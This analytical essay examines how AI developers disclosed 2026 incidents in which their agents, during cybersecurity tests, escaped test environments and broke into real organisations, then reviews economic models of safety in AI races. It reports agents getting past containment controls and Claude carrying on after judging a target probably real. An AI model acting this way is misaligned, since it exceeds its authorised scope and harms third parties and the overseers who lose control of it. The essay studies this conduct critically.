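*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives the dates for the Hugging Face breach, and *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) gives those for the Anthropic breaches. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) covers the Meta incident. Most dates for the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal come from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets them out in Australian time, and *OpenAI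 Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the public announcement.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
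| Meta's model at an unnamed company | No date reported | No date reported | No date reported | By 5 August, from the press and then Meta |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |

The incidents differed in seriousness. At Hugging Face, the agents downloaded four private collections of code. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Meta's model changed something in the other company's internal system. The agent in Australia read non-public files, but neither OpenAI nor the government found that it had seen any patient's records.

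The dates in the column for when the developer knew are the least certain, because they depend on what counts as knowing. OpenAI spotted the attack on Hugging Face on 19 July and told the public two days later, which is very fast. But Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI conceded in August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Counting from 26 May, the public waited eight weeks to learn that models could reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment, and the attack happened during that time.

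In the Medicare case, 97 days passed between the breach and the announcement. For the first 54, as far as the documents show, OpenAI didn't know about the breach. It then held the information for 29 days before telling anyone in Australia, and the announcement came 14 days after it emailed the government. The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. The agency's staff did not confirm the weakness until 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. By then, officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

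Most of the delay in the Medicare case, and in at least the earliest of Anthropic's cases, therefore came before anyone at the company had noticed a breach. The theory of disclosure timing does not explain that part of the delay. A developer could save more time by reading its own test records sooner than by publishing faster.

### Did one confession bring out the others?

July 2026 at first looks like a clear case of clustered disclosure. OpenAI published bad news, Anthropic followed nine days later, and Meta's case was public within another six days. The content also fits. People had just read about models breaking out of a sealed test environment when Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported something milder. A misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet while their instructions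 said they weren't. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and a developer at level 2 would say much the same.

But in the model of Acharya and colleagues, the company already has its news and is withholding it. Anthropic says it did not know about its three incidents before OpenAI's announcement, which prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, when staff came across suspicious records, and found all three incidents the next day.

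Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for those dates, so they can't rule out that someone inside knew earlier. In Anthropic's favour, the organisations affected had not noticed anything, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*, so the company could probably have kept quiet for some time. It also published details that a company managing its image would have left out. In some runs, Claude worked out that its target was probably real and carried on. In a later follow-up, Anthropic wrote that two newer models did much better in a simulation of one of the incidents but still took harmful actions at "concerning rates".

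Anthropic had held the records since April but searched them only after a competitor's embarrassment. It could have found these faults earlier, so its reliability was poor until 21 July and good afterwards.

Meta's case has a simpler explanation. Meta and Anthropic used the same testing contractor, Irregular, which told Gold that the problem was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". When one contractor's mistake affects two companies, their bad news will arrive together whatever their incentives. Irregular had told Meta about the breach, but the public learned of it only when The Information reported it. Meta then confirmed it and promised a full account once it had the facts. Meta may have been about to publish anyway, but it's the only one of the three companies for which the record is consistent with simply hoping that nobody would ask.

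During 2026, all three companies' models became good enough at hacking that flaws in test set-ups, which weaker models would never have exploited, led to real break-ins. The accidents would therefore have clustered in the middle of the year even if every company had reported each one on the day it happened.

The Medicare breach fits the model worst. OpenAI found the breach itself. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began a wide review of its models' behaviour after the July attacks. The breach was mild compared with that summer's other incidents, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Under the model, a company would release such news quickly, while people feared worse. OpenAI instead published a long technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, and Australia heard nothing about its own portal for another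 two weeks. OpenAI told ITPro, in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". That may be true, since it was searching billions of runs and had many incidents to sort through. Legal review may also have added to the delay, because admitting a breach to a foreign government is riskier than admitting one to a company in the same industry.

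On the evidence so far, strategic waiting explains little of the 2026 sequence. A rival's candour had a large effect, mainly because other developers learned from it what to look for. Developers can police each other this way without hostility. OpenAI reported only on itself, and nine days later the public knew about three break-ins by its main competitor's models. Anthropic then urged other developers to run the same kind of review.

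One company's delay can also postpone other companies' discoveries. If OpenAI had announced in late May that its models were getting out, Anthropic might have searched its records about eight weeks sooner than it did. Any of Anthropic's three incidents that happened after May might then have been prevented.

The silence of the remaining developers is harder to interpret. A developer that reported nothing after July may have searched and found nothing, never searched, or found something too bad to publish.

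### What candour cost

On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, asking the court to order changes and impose financial penalties. The state drew partly on the company's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A lawyer at any other developer could conclude that each incident report the company publishes may be cited in a future lawsuit against it.

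However, the suit does more than punish OpenAI for its honesty. California says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company had made public. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If the two counts cover the same kind of event, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of the incidents, but they may not, since an agent can misbehave without anyone losing control of it.

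The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, discouraging staff from speaking up, and obstructing the investigation. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published its own technical report and an independent one, and that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

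OpenAI has a point about being singled out. California's attorney general said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he has sued only OpenAI. The reason may be OpenAI's conduct rather than its candour. Its agents got past controls meant to contain them after its staff had seen warning signs, while Anthropic's models were connected to the internet by mistake.

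Such a lawsuit's effect on other companies' openness depends on what happens to companies that hide incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $100 million in fines and legal fees, and a hidden incident has a one in five chance of coming out anyway. The company will report only if being caught would cost more than $500 million. A state can therefore encourage reports by going easier on companies that come forward, by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, or by making hidden incidents more likely to come out. California's case could both discourage and encourage reporting, because the state is suing OpenAI over the incidents it reported as well as those it allegedly kept back. Other developers will have more reason to stay silent if a court penalises only the break-ins, and less if it penalises the gap between 80 and the public count.

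Disclosure may also lead to fines in Europe. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in an account carried by Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. At the pace of Anthropic's third quarter, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. The companies may avoid fines, since some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and that these tests were research. But other developers will have noticed that the two companies Bloomberg named were also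 the first two to come forward in July.

### Delay that protects the public

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the two companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before publishing. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

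Two companies are concealing something important about everyone's security, but publishing it in full might have done more harm than good. An attacker could use the details at once, while banks and governments need months or years to replace their cryptography. The fault is also not in Claude or ChatGPT, so neither company was protecting sales of a defective product by withholding the details.

Justified and strategic delay differ mainly in whether they keep information from people who would use it to do harm or from people who could have used it to protect themselves. The cryptography statement withholds the attack method but gives the warning. Organisations that rely on older cryptography now know to hurry, and they can move to the newer standards without learning which algorithm is weak. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive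 American networks to speed up. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was real and that it too saw no immediate danger, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, so the public doesn't have to rely on the two companies' word alone.

OpenAI's month of silence over Medicare fails the same test. Only the Australian agency could repair the portal, and the weakness was still there when its staff checked in September. OpenAI had good reason to keep the technical details out of the newspapers until then, but no comparable reason to keep them from the agency. Even if it was still checking the facts, it could have sent a short warning in August and the full findings later. The prime minister objected to the manner of the disclosure as well as the delay. OpenAI used a tip-off mailbox, which was an odd choice when its chief executive could reach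 him by telephone. Anthropic's timing is easier to defend, since it took three days to tell the organisations it could reach and three more to tell everyone else.

Even a well-justified delay can last too long. A company has little reason to end a silence that has become convenient, and outsiders who don't know the secret can't tell when it is safe to publish. Google's Project Zero deals with this by setting a 90-day deadline in advance. Cryptographic weaknesses may need far longer, but the case for some limit is strong, because two companies found these weaknesses independently and a third may find them without telling any government.

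## How the distance between leader and followers affects safety

A developer can disclose only the faults it has found, and looking for them takes staff, computing power and time that could go into a better model. A company well ahead of its competitors can spare these more easily. But those competitors may skip tests to catch up, and their progress may make the leader hurry too. Economists who have modelled such races disagree about which effect is stronger, mostly because they make different assumptions about who suffers when something goes wrong.

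### How much care a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which rules it out. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster destroys the prize for everyone. The model uses "enmity" to measure how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If enmity is 0.8, the team considers a rival's victory 80% as bad.

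Suppose enmity is 0.8, the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability, and everyone knows it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, gives the leader's safety in this case as its lead divided by enmity. That is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%.

The leader can't raise its safety above 0.25, because the follower would then do better by overtaking. To overtake a leader at 0.25, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, which would leave it a 5% chance of enjoying the prize. If it accepts defeat, there is a 25% chance that all goes well, and it values that outcome at a fifth of a victory, which makes defeat worth as much to it as a 5% chance of victory. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would double the leader's safety to 0.5, and a lead of 0.8 would let the leader take every precaution.

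More teams make a close finish more likely. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and 0.6, the average chance of disaster is 75% with two teams and 87.5% with five.

Competitors could also reduce the danger by making it less bad to lose. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the companies pledge half, and regard a donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.45. Owning shares in a rival should work similarly. Google holds a stake in Anthropic, so it loses less if Anthropic comes first.

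In this model, the leader is ahead in capability. Anthropic doesn't clearly have that lead, so the model gives no reason to expect it to be more careful. A high share price can help the company hire more testers, but it doesn't give the company more time before a competitor's next release.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that companies rush more when they have more competitors. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts some resources from safety to speed and makes AGI, if it comes, more likely to end in catastrophe.

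Suppose a company's chance of winning equals its share of all the companies' combined speed. If one of two equal companies goes 10% faster, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. If one of five does so, its chance rises from 20% to 21.6%, a relative increase of about 8%. A company with no rivals is already certain to win, so going faster doesn't improve its chance.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size. Mergers improve welfare under some conditions.

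### When a leader will wait for its rivals

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two companies that can see what the other has done and change speed at any moment.

In their model, the safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises steadily at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. If that company goes above it, both companies face the same hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company that develops at top speed raises its own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

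The danger depends only on how advanced the leader is, so only the leader can reduce it by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh describe a pattern called pacing, in which the leader slows to the threshold's speed, or pauses if it is already somewhat above the threshold, while the follower races until it catches up. Both companies then keep to the threshold. In the other pattern, called racing, both go at top speed forever. Either pattern can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing only its own behaviour.

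In one of the paper's numerical cases, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is one half and the effective hazard is 0.9. The effective hazard is the constant level of danger that would make racing as unattractive as the real, rising danger does. If the unit of time is a decade, a company's own development adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's development subtracts 10%, and the hazard from racing is 9% a year. The companies discount future profit at 30% a year.

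Profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both pace, but racing brings a 9% yearly hazard of losing everything. Each company values pacing forever at 4.00 years of its current profit and racing forever at 3.45 years. In general, pacing can be an equilibrium only if the effective hazard is at least (1−*g*)(*α*−*β*), the extra growth that both companies get from racing. Here that threshold is 0.5 per decade, or 5% a year.

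A company that expects its rival to race whatever happens, however, will keep racing. If it slows down, it gives up ten percentage points of growth from its own development and gets no restraint in return, while the hazard is only 9%. Racing remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1−*g*)*α*, which is 10% a year here.

At 9%, two identical companies facing the same dangers might slow down or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Public statements therefore matter somewhat, because they can change those expectations. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's call for slower development in September, they made no enforceable commitment, but they may have made it easier for each company to believe that the others would slow down.

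Fudenberg and Koh also consider a leader that is exactly at the threshold and, in the decade version, one year ahead. If it slows to half speed, the follower needs two years to catch up. Slowing is worth 3.70 years of profit to the leader if both companies then pace. If the follower keeps racing after it catches up, slowing is worth only 3.40 years, less than the 3.45 years the leader would get from racing immediately.

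A longer lead makes the leader less willing to wait. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 9% a year, the paper's formulas imply that a leader more than about 2.9 years ahead will race forever. Both companies benefit from pacing together, but only after the follower has caught up, which takes longer when the lead is larger. Until then, the follower's progress cancels out the growth in the leader's profit.

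In Armstrong's model, a longer lead always makes the leader safer, because the race has a finish and a big enough lead guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish, and the leader earns money from being ahead, which it gives up by waiting. AI development in 2026 looks more like the second case, since companies sell each model they develop along the way. But if developers believe that one breakthrough will decide the winner, Armstrong's model fits better.

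Faster safety research would help a great deal. If the threshold rose at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, the two limits would fall to 2% and 4% a year, and mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a flat hazard of 9%. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader would keep racing rather than wait.

The model probably understates the danger of a careless follower, because it assumes the follower poses no danger while it stays behind the leader. In reality, a less capable AI system with poor safeguards can still break into a company's network. The model also assumes that every disaster ruins both companies equally. If most disasters instead harmed the public and left the companies in business, the companies would have less financial reason to slow down.

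### What secrecy does to restraint

Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, so competitors couldn't have measured those abilities from outside. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases the results.

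When cheating takes time to detect, a company can pretend to hold back while it develops at top speed. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheating company has built a lead that it keeps. Restraint lasts only if rivals detect cheating quickly enough, or if the danger is so high that companies would hold back anyway.

The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the danger. In the decade version of the example, it is about six years with a flat hazard of 9% a year, but only about ten and a half months at 6%. The two companies still prefer pacing to racing at 6%, but by a smaller margin, so less secrecy is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

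A developer that keeps quiet about its internal models therefore leaves customers uninformed and also makes its rivals less willing to slow down, because they can't check that it has slowed down itself. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting access inside the company, could shorten the delay.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. They were surprised to find that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. In their model, a team can use what it learns only once, to work out how much safety it must sacrifice to win, whereas companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use what they learn to catch a cheat and respond. Learning that a rival is close behind may therefore make a race worse, but continuing evidence that the rival is holding back may help stop one.

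### What one careful developer can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the race in months and percentages, which belong to a scenario and are not forecasts. Three equal developers pass through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all.

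In the scenario, three racing developers spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the single rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, though. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted how strongly the prize attracts developers until those racing chose to spend half their computing power on research. The model's result is that under a common rule, developers would almost stop capability research, spending only 0.06% of their computing power on it. This would lower the chance of catastrophe from 25% to about 4%.

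Gan explains the gap by asking how much another month of delay must reduce danger before a developer accepts the delay. Under a common rule, the month has to lower cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for profits arriving later. A developer acting alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. The fear of losing the prize to a rival raises it to about 8.3 points.

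Developers rush both because of the prize and because they don't count all the danger they create. These causes multiply each other, so how much removing the prize helps depends on whether the other cause is still present. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between the two chances of catastrophe. If developers already count all the danger they create, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39%.

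More developers make the race faster in the scenario.

| Number of racing developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

This pattern depends on the assumption that if all developers spend the same share of their computing power on research, the total danger is the same however many of them there are. Each new competitor then reduces the part that any one developer causes. Gan also tried assuming that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. In that case, adding developers beyond the third can make each one slow down a little, but the total danger still rises in every case he calculated, up to five developers.

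A single developer that slows down achieves fairly little. If one of three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh here because they assume different sources of danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger comes only from the most advanced system, so it stops growing when the leader stops. Gan assumes that each of three developers adds its own danger, so even if one stops completely, the other two still add theirs. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits dangers that appear only at a new level of capability, such as a model that can escape any known form of containment, while Gan's fits accidents that any capable model might cause. Gan's developers also start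 level, so the scenario can't show what a company with an existing lead would do.

More safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe much less when developers' speed is not limited. If every developer in the scenario devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing developers respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it leaves speed to each company.

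If every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all stay level and none could get ahead by hurrying, and Gan finds that they would therefore slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real publication comes late and incomplete, and it also helps foreign competitors. Still, the result seems to contradict the idea that close races are the most dangerous. A small gap seems to be dangerous mainly when a company can turn it into a lead by cutting corners.

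### When competition makes companies more careful

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a case in which competition leads to more spending on safety. One AI developer supplies a model to several companies that compete for customers, such as travel agencies that use it to answer questions. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can do extra safety training on its own version of the model.

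An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its competitors. A cartel of all the agencies would ignore that gain, because its members would only be taking customers from each other. Competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit.

Suppose the agencies' services are close substitutes and doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that two competing agencies would each put about 1.3 times as much safety data into their chatbots as they would in a cartel, and five agencies about 1.9 times as much. But with five agencies, each earns less and so uses about a fifth less safety data than it would with two.

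Safety work by the developer at the top of the chain benefits every agency, but the developer has to bargain for its share of the benefit. If better training saves the agencies $10 million and the developer can collect only half of this in fees, it will spend at most $5 million on that training. So the developer may invest too little in safety even though it has the most control over the model, while its customers compete to make their own versions safer.

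Tsoy's main model has only one developer and leaves out catastrophes, so it doesn't show what competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would do. But it helps explain why the race models reach much gloomier conclusions. In Tsoy's market, an accident hurts the company that caused it and helps its competitors, whereas a disaster in the race models ruins every company equally, so the safer one wins no customers from it.

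A real failure can hurt both the company responsible and its competitors. California sued only OpenAI over its agents, but alarm about one company's models can also reduce trust in everyone's. Competition should therefore improve safety most when customers can see a failure and trace it to one company, and least when the failure is rare, shared or catastrophic. A follower could compete on the safety that customers can see, much as the smaller cigarette makers advertised their filters, but it would still have a reason to skip expensive tests for dangers its customers will never ask about.

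### People in a laboratory race

All these models assume that companies calculate their interests well. Some researchers have instead watched people play a race game. They based it on a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues used in *To regulate or not* (2019) to study which habits spread when companies imitate successful ones.

In the original game, unsafe development is faster but may cause a setback that costs the company its earnings. If the prize is near and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the companies would all do better by being safe once the risk of a setback passes 33%, but unsafe development keeps spreading until the risk reaches about 78%. When the prize is far away, safe companies tend to win out because the income they earn along the way matters more.

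Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this into a two-player online game. Each player ran a company, and in every round both chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" at the same time. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

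The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner could still lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under the rules, a player can gain by choosing Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player takes a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an average of about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, they average only about 7 points each.

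The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

A further search for patterns found that a rival's last move best predicted a player's choice. For a player in an average position who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. If both had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

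The second finding, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. It is barely statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was reversed, and those in front were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to take risks. A player who finished behind kept its earnings and never faced the setback, so choosing Unsafe could hurt it only if it caught up. In reality, a trailing company's model can cause an accident even if the company never takes the lead.

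In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game and compared 60 records from each model with the records of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

They also ran races with three to five players, using two small OpenAI models. The table shows how often a model chose Unsafe when it was leading, in the middle or last. In one version, they told GPT-5-nano that its company's boss liked taking risks.

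| Model and instructions | Leading | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, neutral | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-loving boss | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, neutral | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

With neutral instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the human study would suggest, while GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded to its position. With a risk-loving boss, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was ahead, probably because Unsafe moves are faster, so the players that choose them the most end up in the lead. The same effect could hide or distort a real effect of position in the human data.

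The models may not have followed the game well either. Pham and colleagues found that another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

The experiments only weakly support the idea that falling behind makes people careless. They better support the idea that people cut corners when a rival does, though this is a correlation that the researchers found after their predictions had failed. Unlike AI developers, the people playing for points and the language models in these experiments had no boards, regulators or customers to answer to.

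### Critics who have cut their own safety work

A follower in a race has reason to expose the leader's faults because it might win customers and because a scandal that delays the leader gives the follower time to catch up. A three-month delay at the leader would improve a follower's odds of beating it to the prize by about a quarter, on Gan's figures.

But a follower in a hurry may have given up the staff and testing tools it needs to criticize the leader well. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each relied on staff and tools it already had for checking its own. A developer that has moved those staff to product work will find fewer faults in its own models and in its competitors', so it will have less evidence against the leader even if it has a strong motive to attack it.

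A critic that skips tests also becomes easier to attack in return, because each skipped test makes it more likely that the leader will have a fault to expose in the critic. In the invented example of retaliation, the critic gained 1.25% of market revenue by exposing the leader and lost 3.25% when the leader exposed an equally bad fault in the critic. If the leader always retaliates when it can, the critic does better to keep quiet once the chance that the leader can expose such a fault is above about 38%.

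A company with a poor safety record, such as xAI, has less to fear from retaliation, but its accusations are easy to dismiss unless they come with a test that others can repeat. Preparing such a test takes careful safety work, which a hurried company is likely to have cut.

The leader, by contrast, may have enough money to keep its testers but little to gain from criticising a small competitor. If followers respond to a large gap by doing less safety work, their models will have more faults and they will be less able to find them. Neither the followers nor the leader will then have much reason to look for those faults, so outside testers, customers or an accident will have to reveal them.

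## Whether rivals copy the leader's safety practices

A careful leader could make its rivals safer if its safety practices attract staff and customers, because rivals who want the same people would have a reason to copy those practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "race to the top". Anthropic mainly justifies building frontier models by saying that its example makes other developers' models safer.

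### The argument and the evidence for it

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways in which one company can influence the others. Other companies can use the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices. And its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry.

His evidence is mostly about recruiting. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

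Amodei names no practice, company or date, so outsiders can't check his claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog, thezvi, worries that job candidates will cite Anthropic's safety practices to fit in there, and that rivals will then overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

Even if rivals copy the leader's safety practices to avoid losing researchers, they are more likely to copy the cheaper ones. Suppose a practice draws 20 researchers a year away from a rival, and each is worth $5 million a year to it. The rival loses $100 million a year by not copying the practice, so it will copy one that costs $10 million, such as writing and publishing a safety policy, but not one that costs $1 billion in delayed sales. If candidates can't tell a thorough version of a practice from a superficial one, the rival will choose the cheaper, superficial version.

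Amodei says the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, which can pull others up "with more force", though he adds in a footnote that it works to some extent from behind. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured either effect, but if copying cut every developer's chance of causing a disaster by a fifth and the extra speed raised it by a quarter, they would cancel out.

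It would count against the claim that a leader's example makes its rivals safer if rivals adopted a practice only when a government asked for it or after an accident frightened the whole industry. It would also count against the claim if they announced the same practices as the leader without carrying them out, skipped the expensive ones, or followed the leader when it lowered its standards.

### Written safety policies

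The longest-running test began on 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards if its models reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI (2023) introduced its own version, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI.

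Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months.

Governments also pressed developers to publish safety policies. In autumn 2023 the British government asked the leading developers to do so before a summit at Bletchley Park in November. A week before that summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on its framework. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days earlier. The other nine companies in Williams and Freund's count published theirs after the Seoul promise, several of them just before the deadline.

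So the market alone can explain at most two of the 11 cases, and probably neither fully. But Anthropic's example may have influenced the rest through governments, which needed something specific to ask for. Before Bletchley, Britain published guidance recommending "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to the name of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had wanted such policies to become voluntary standards or to shape laws. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to have frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since written a separate governance framework for its legal obligations, and Anthropic has a compliance framework.

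The industry's most widely copied safety practice came from Anthropic in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead of it in revenue and valuation. So the case also doesn't support the idea that a company has to lead the market for rivals to copy its safety practices.

Adopting a safety framework is much easier than following a demanding one. xAI's August 2025 framework required little, and its limit on lying was lax. Anthropic, however, built classifiers to comply with its own policy. These programs, which the company switched on in May 2025, screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that "some companies" have since added similar filters, which is better evidence for Amodei's claim than the number of published frameworks.

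### A promise matched within hours

By September 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). As a first step, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Amodei called on governments to make other companies do the same. Sam Altman promised the same access that day.

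OpenAI matched this promise within hours, after taking three months to match Anthropic's first safety policy. The faster response fits the claim that a leader has more influence, but since the Hugging Face attack in July, both companies had also been under pressure to show that they had their models under control.

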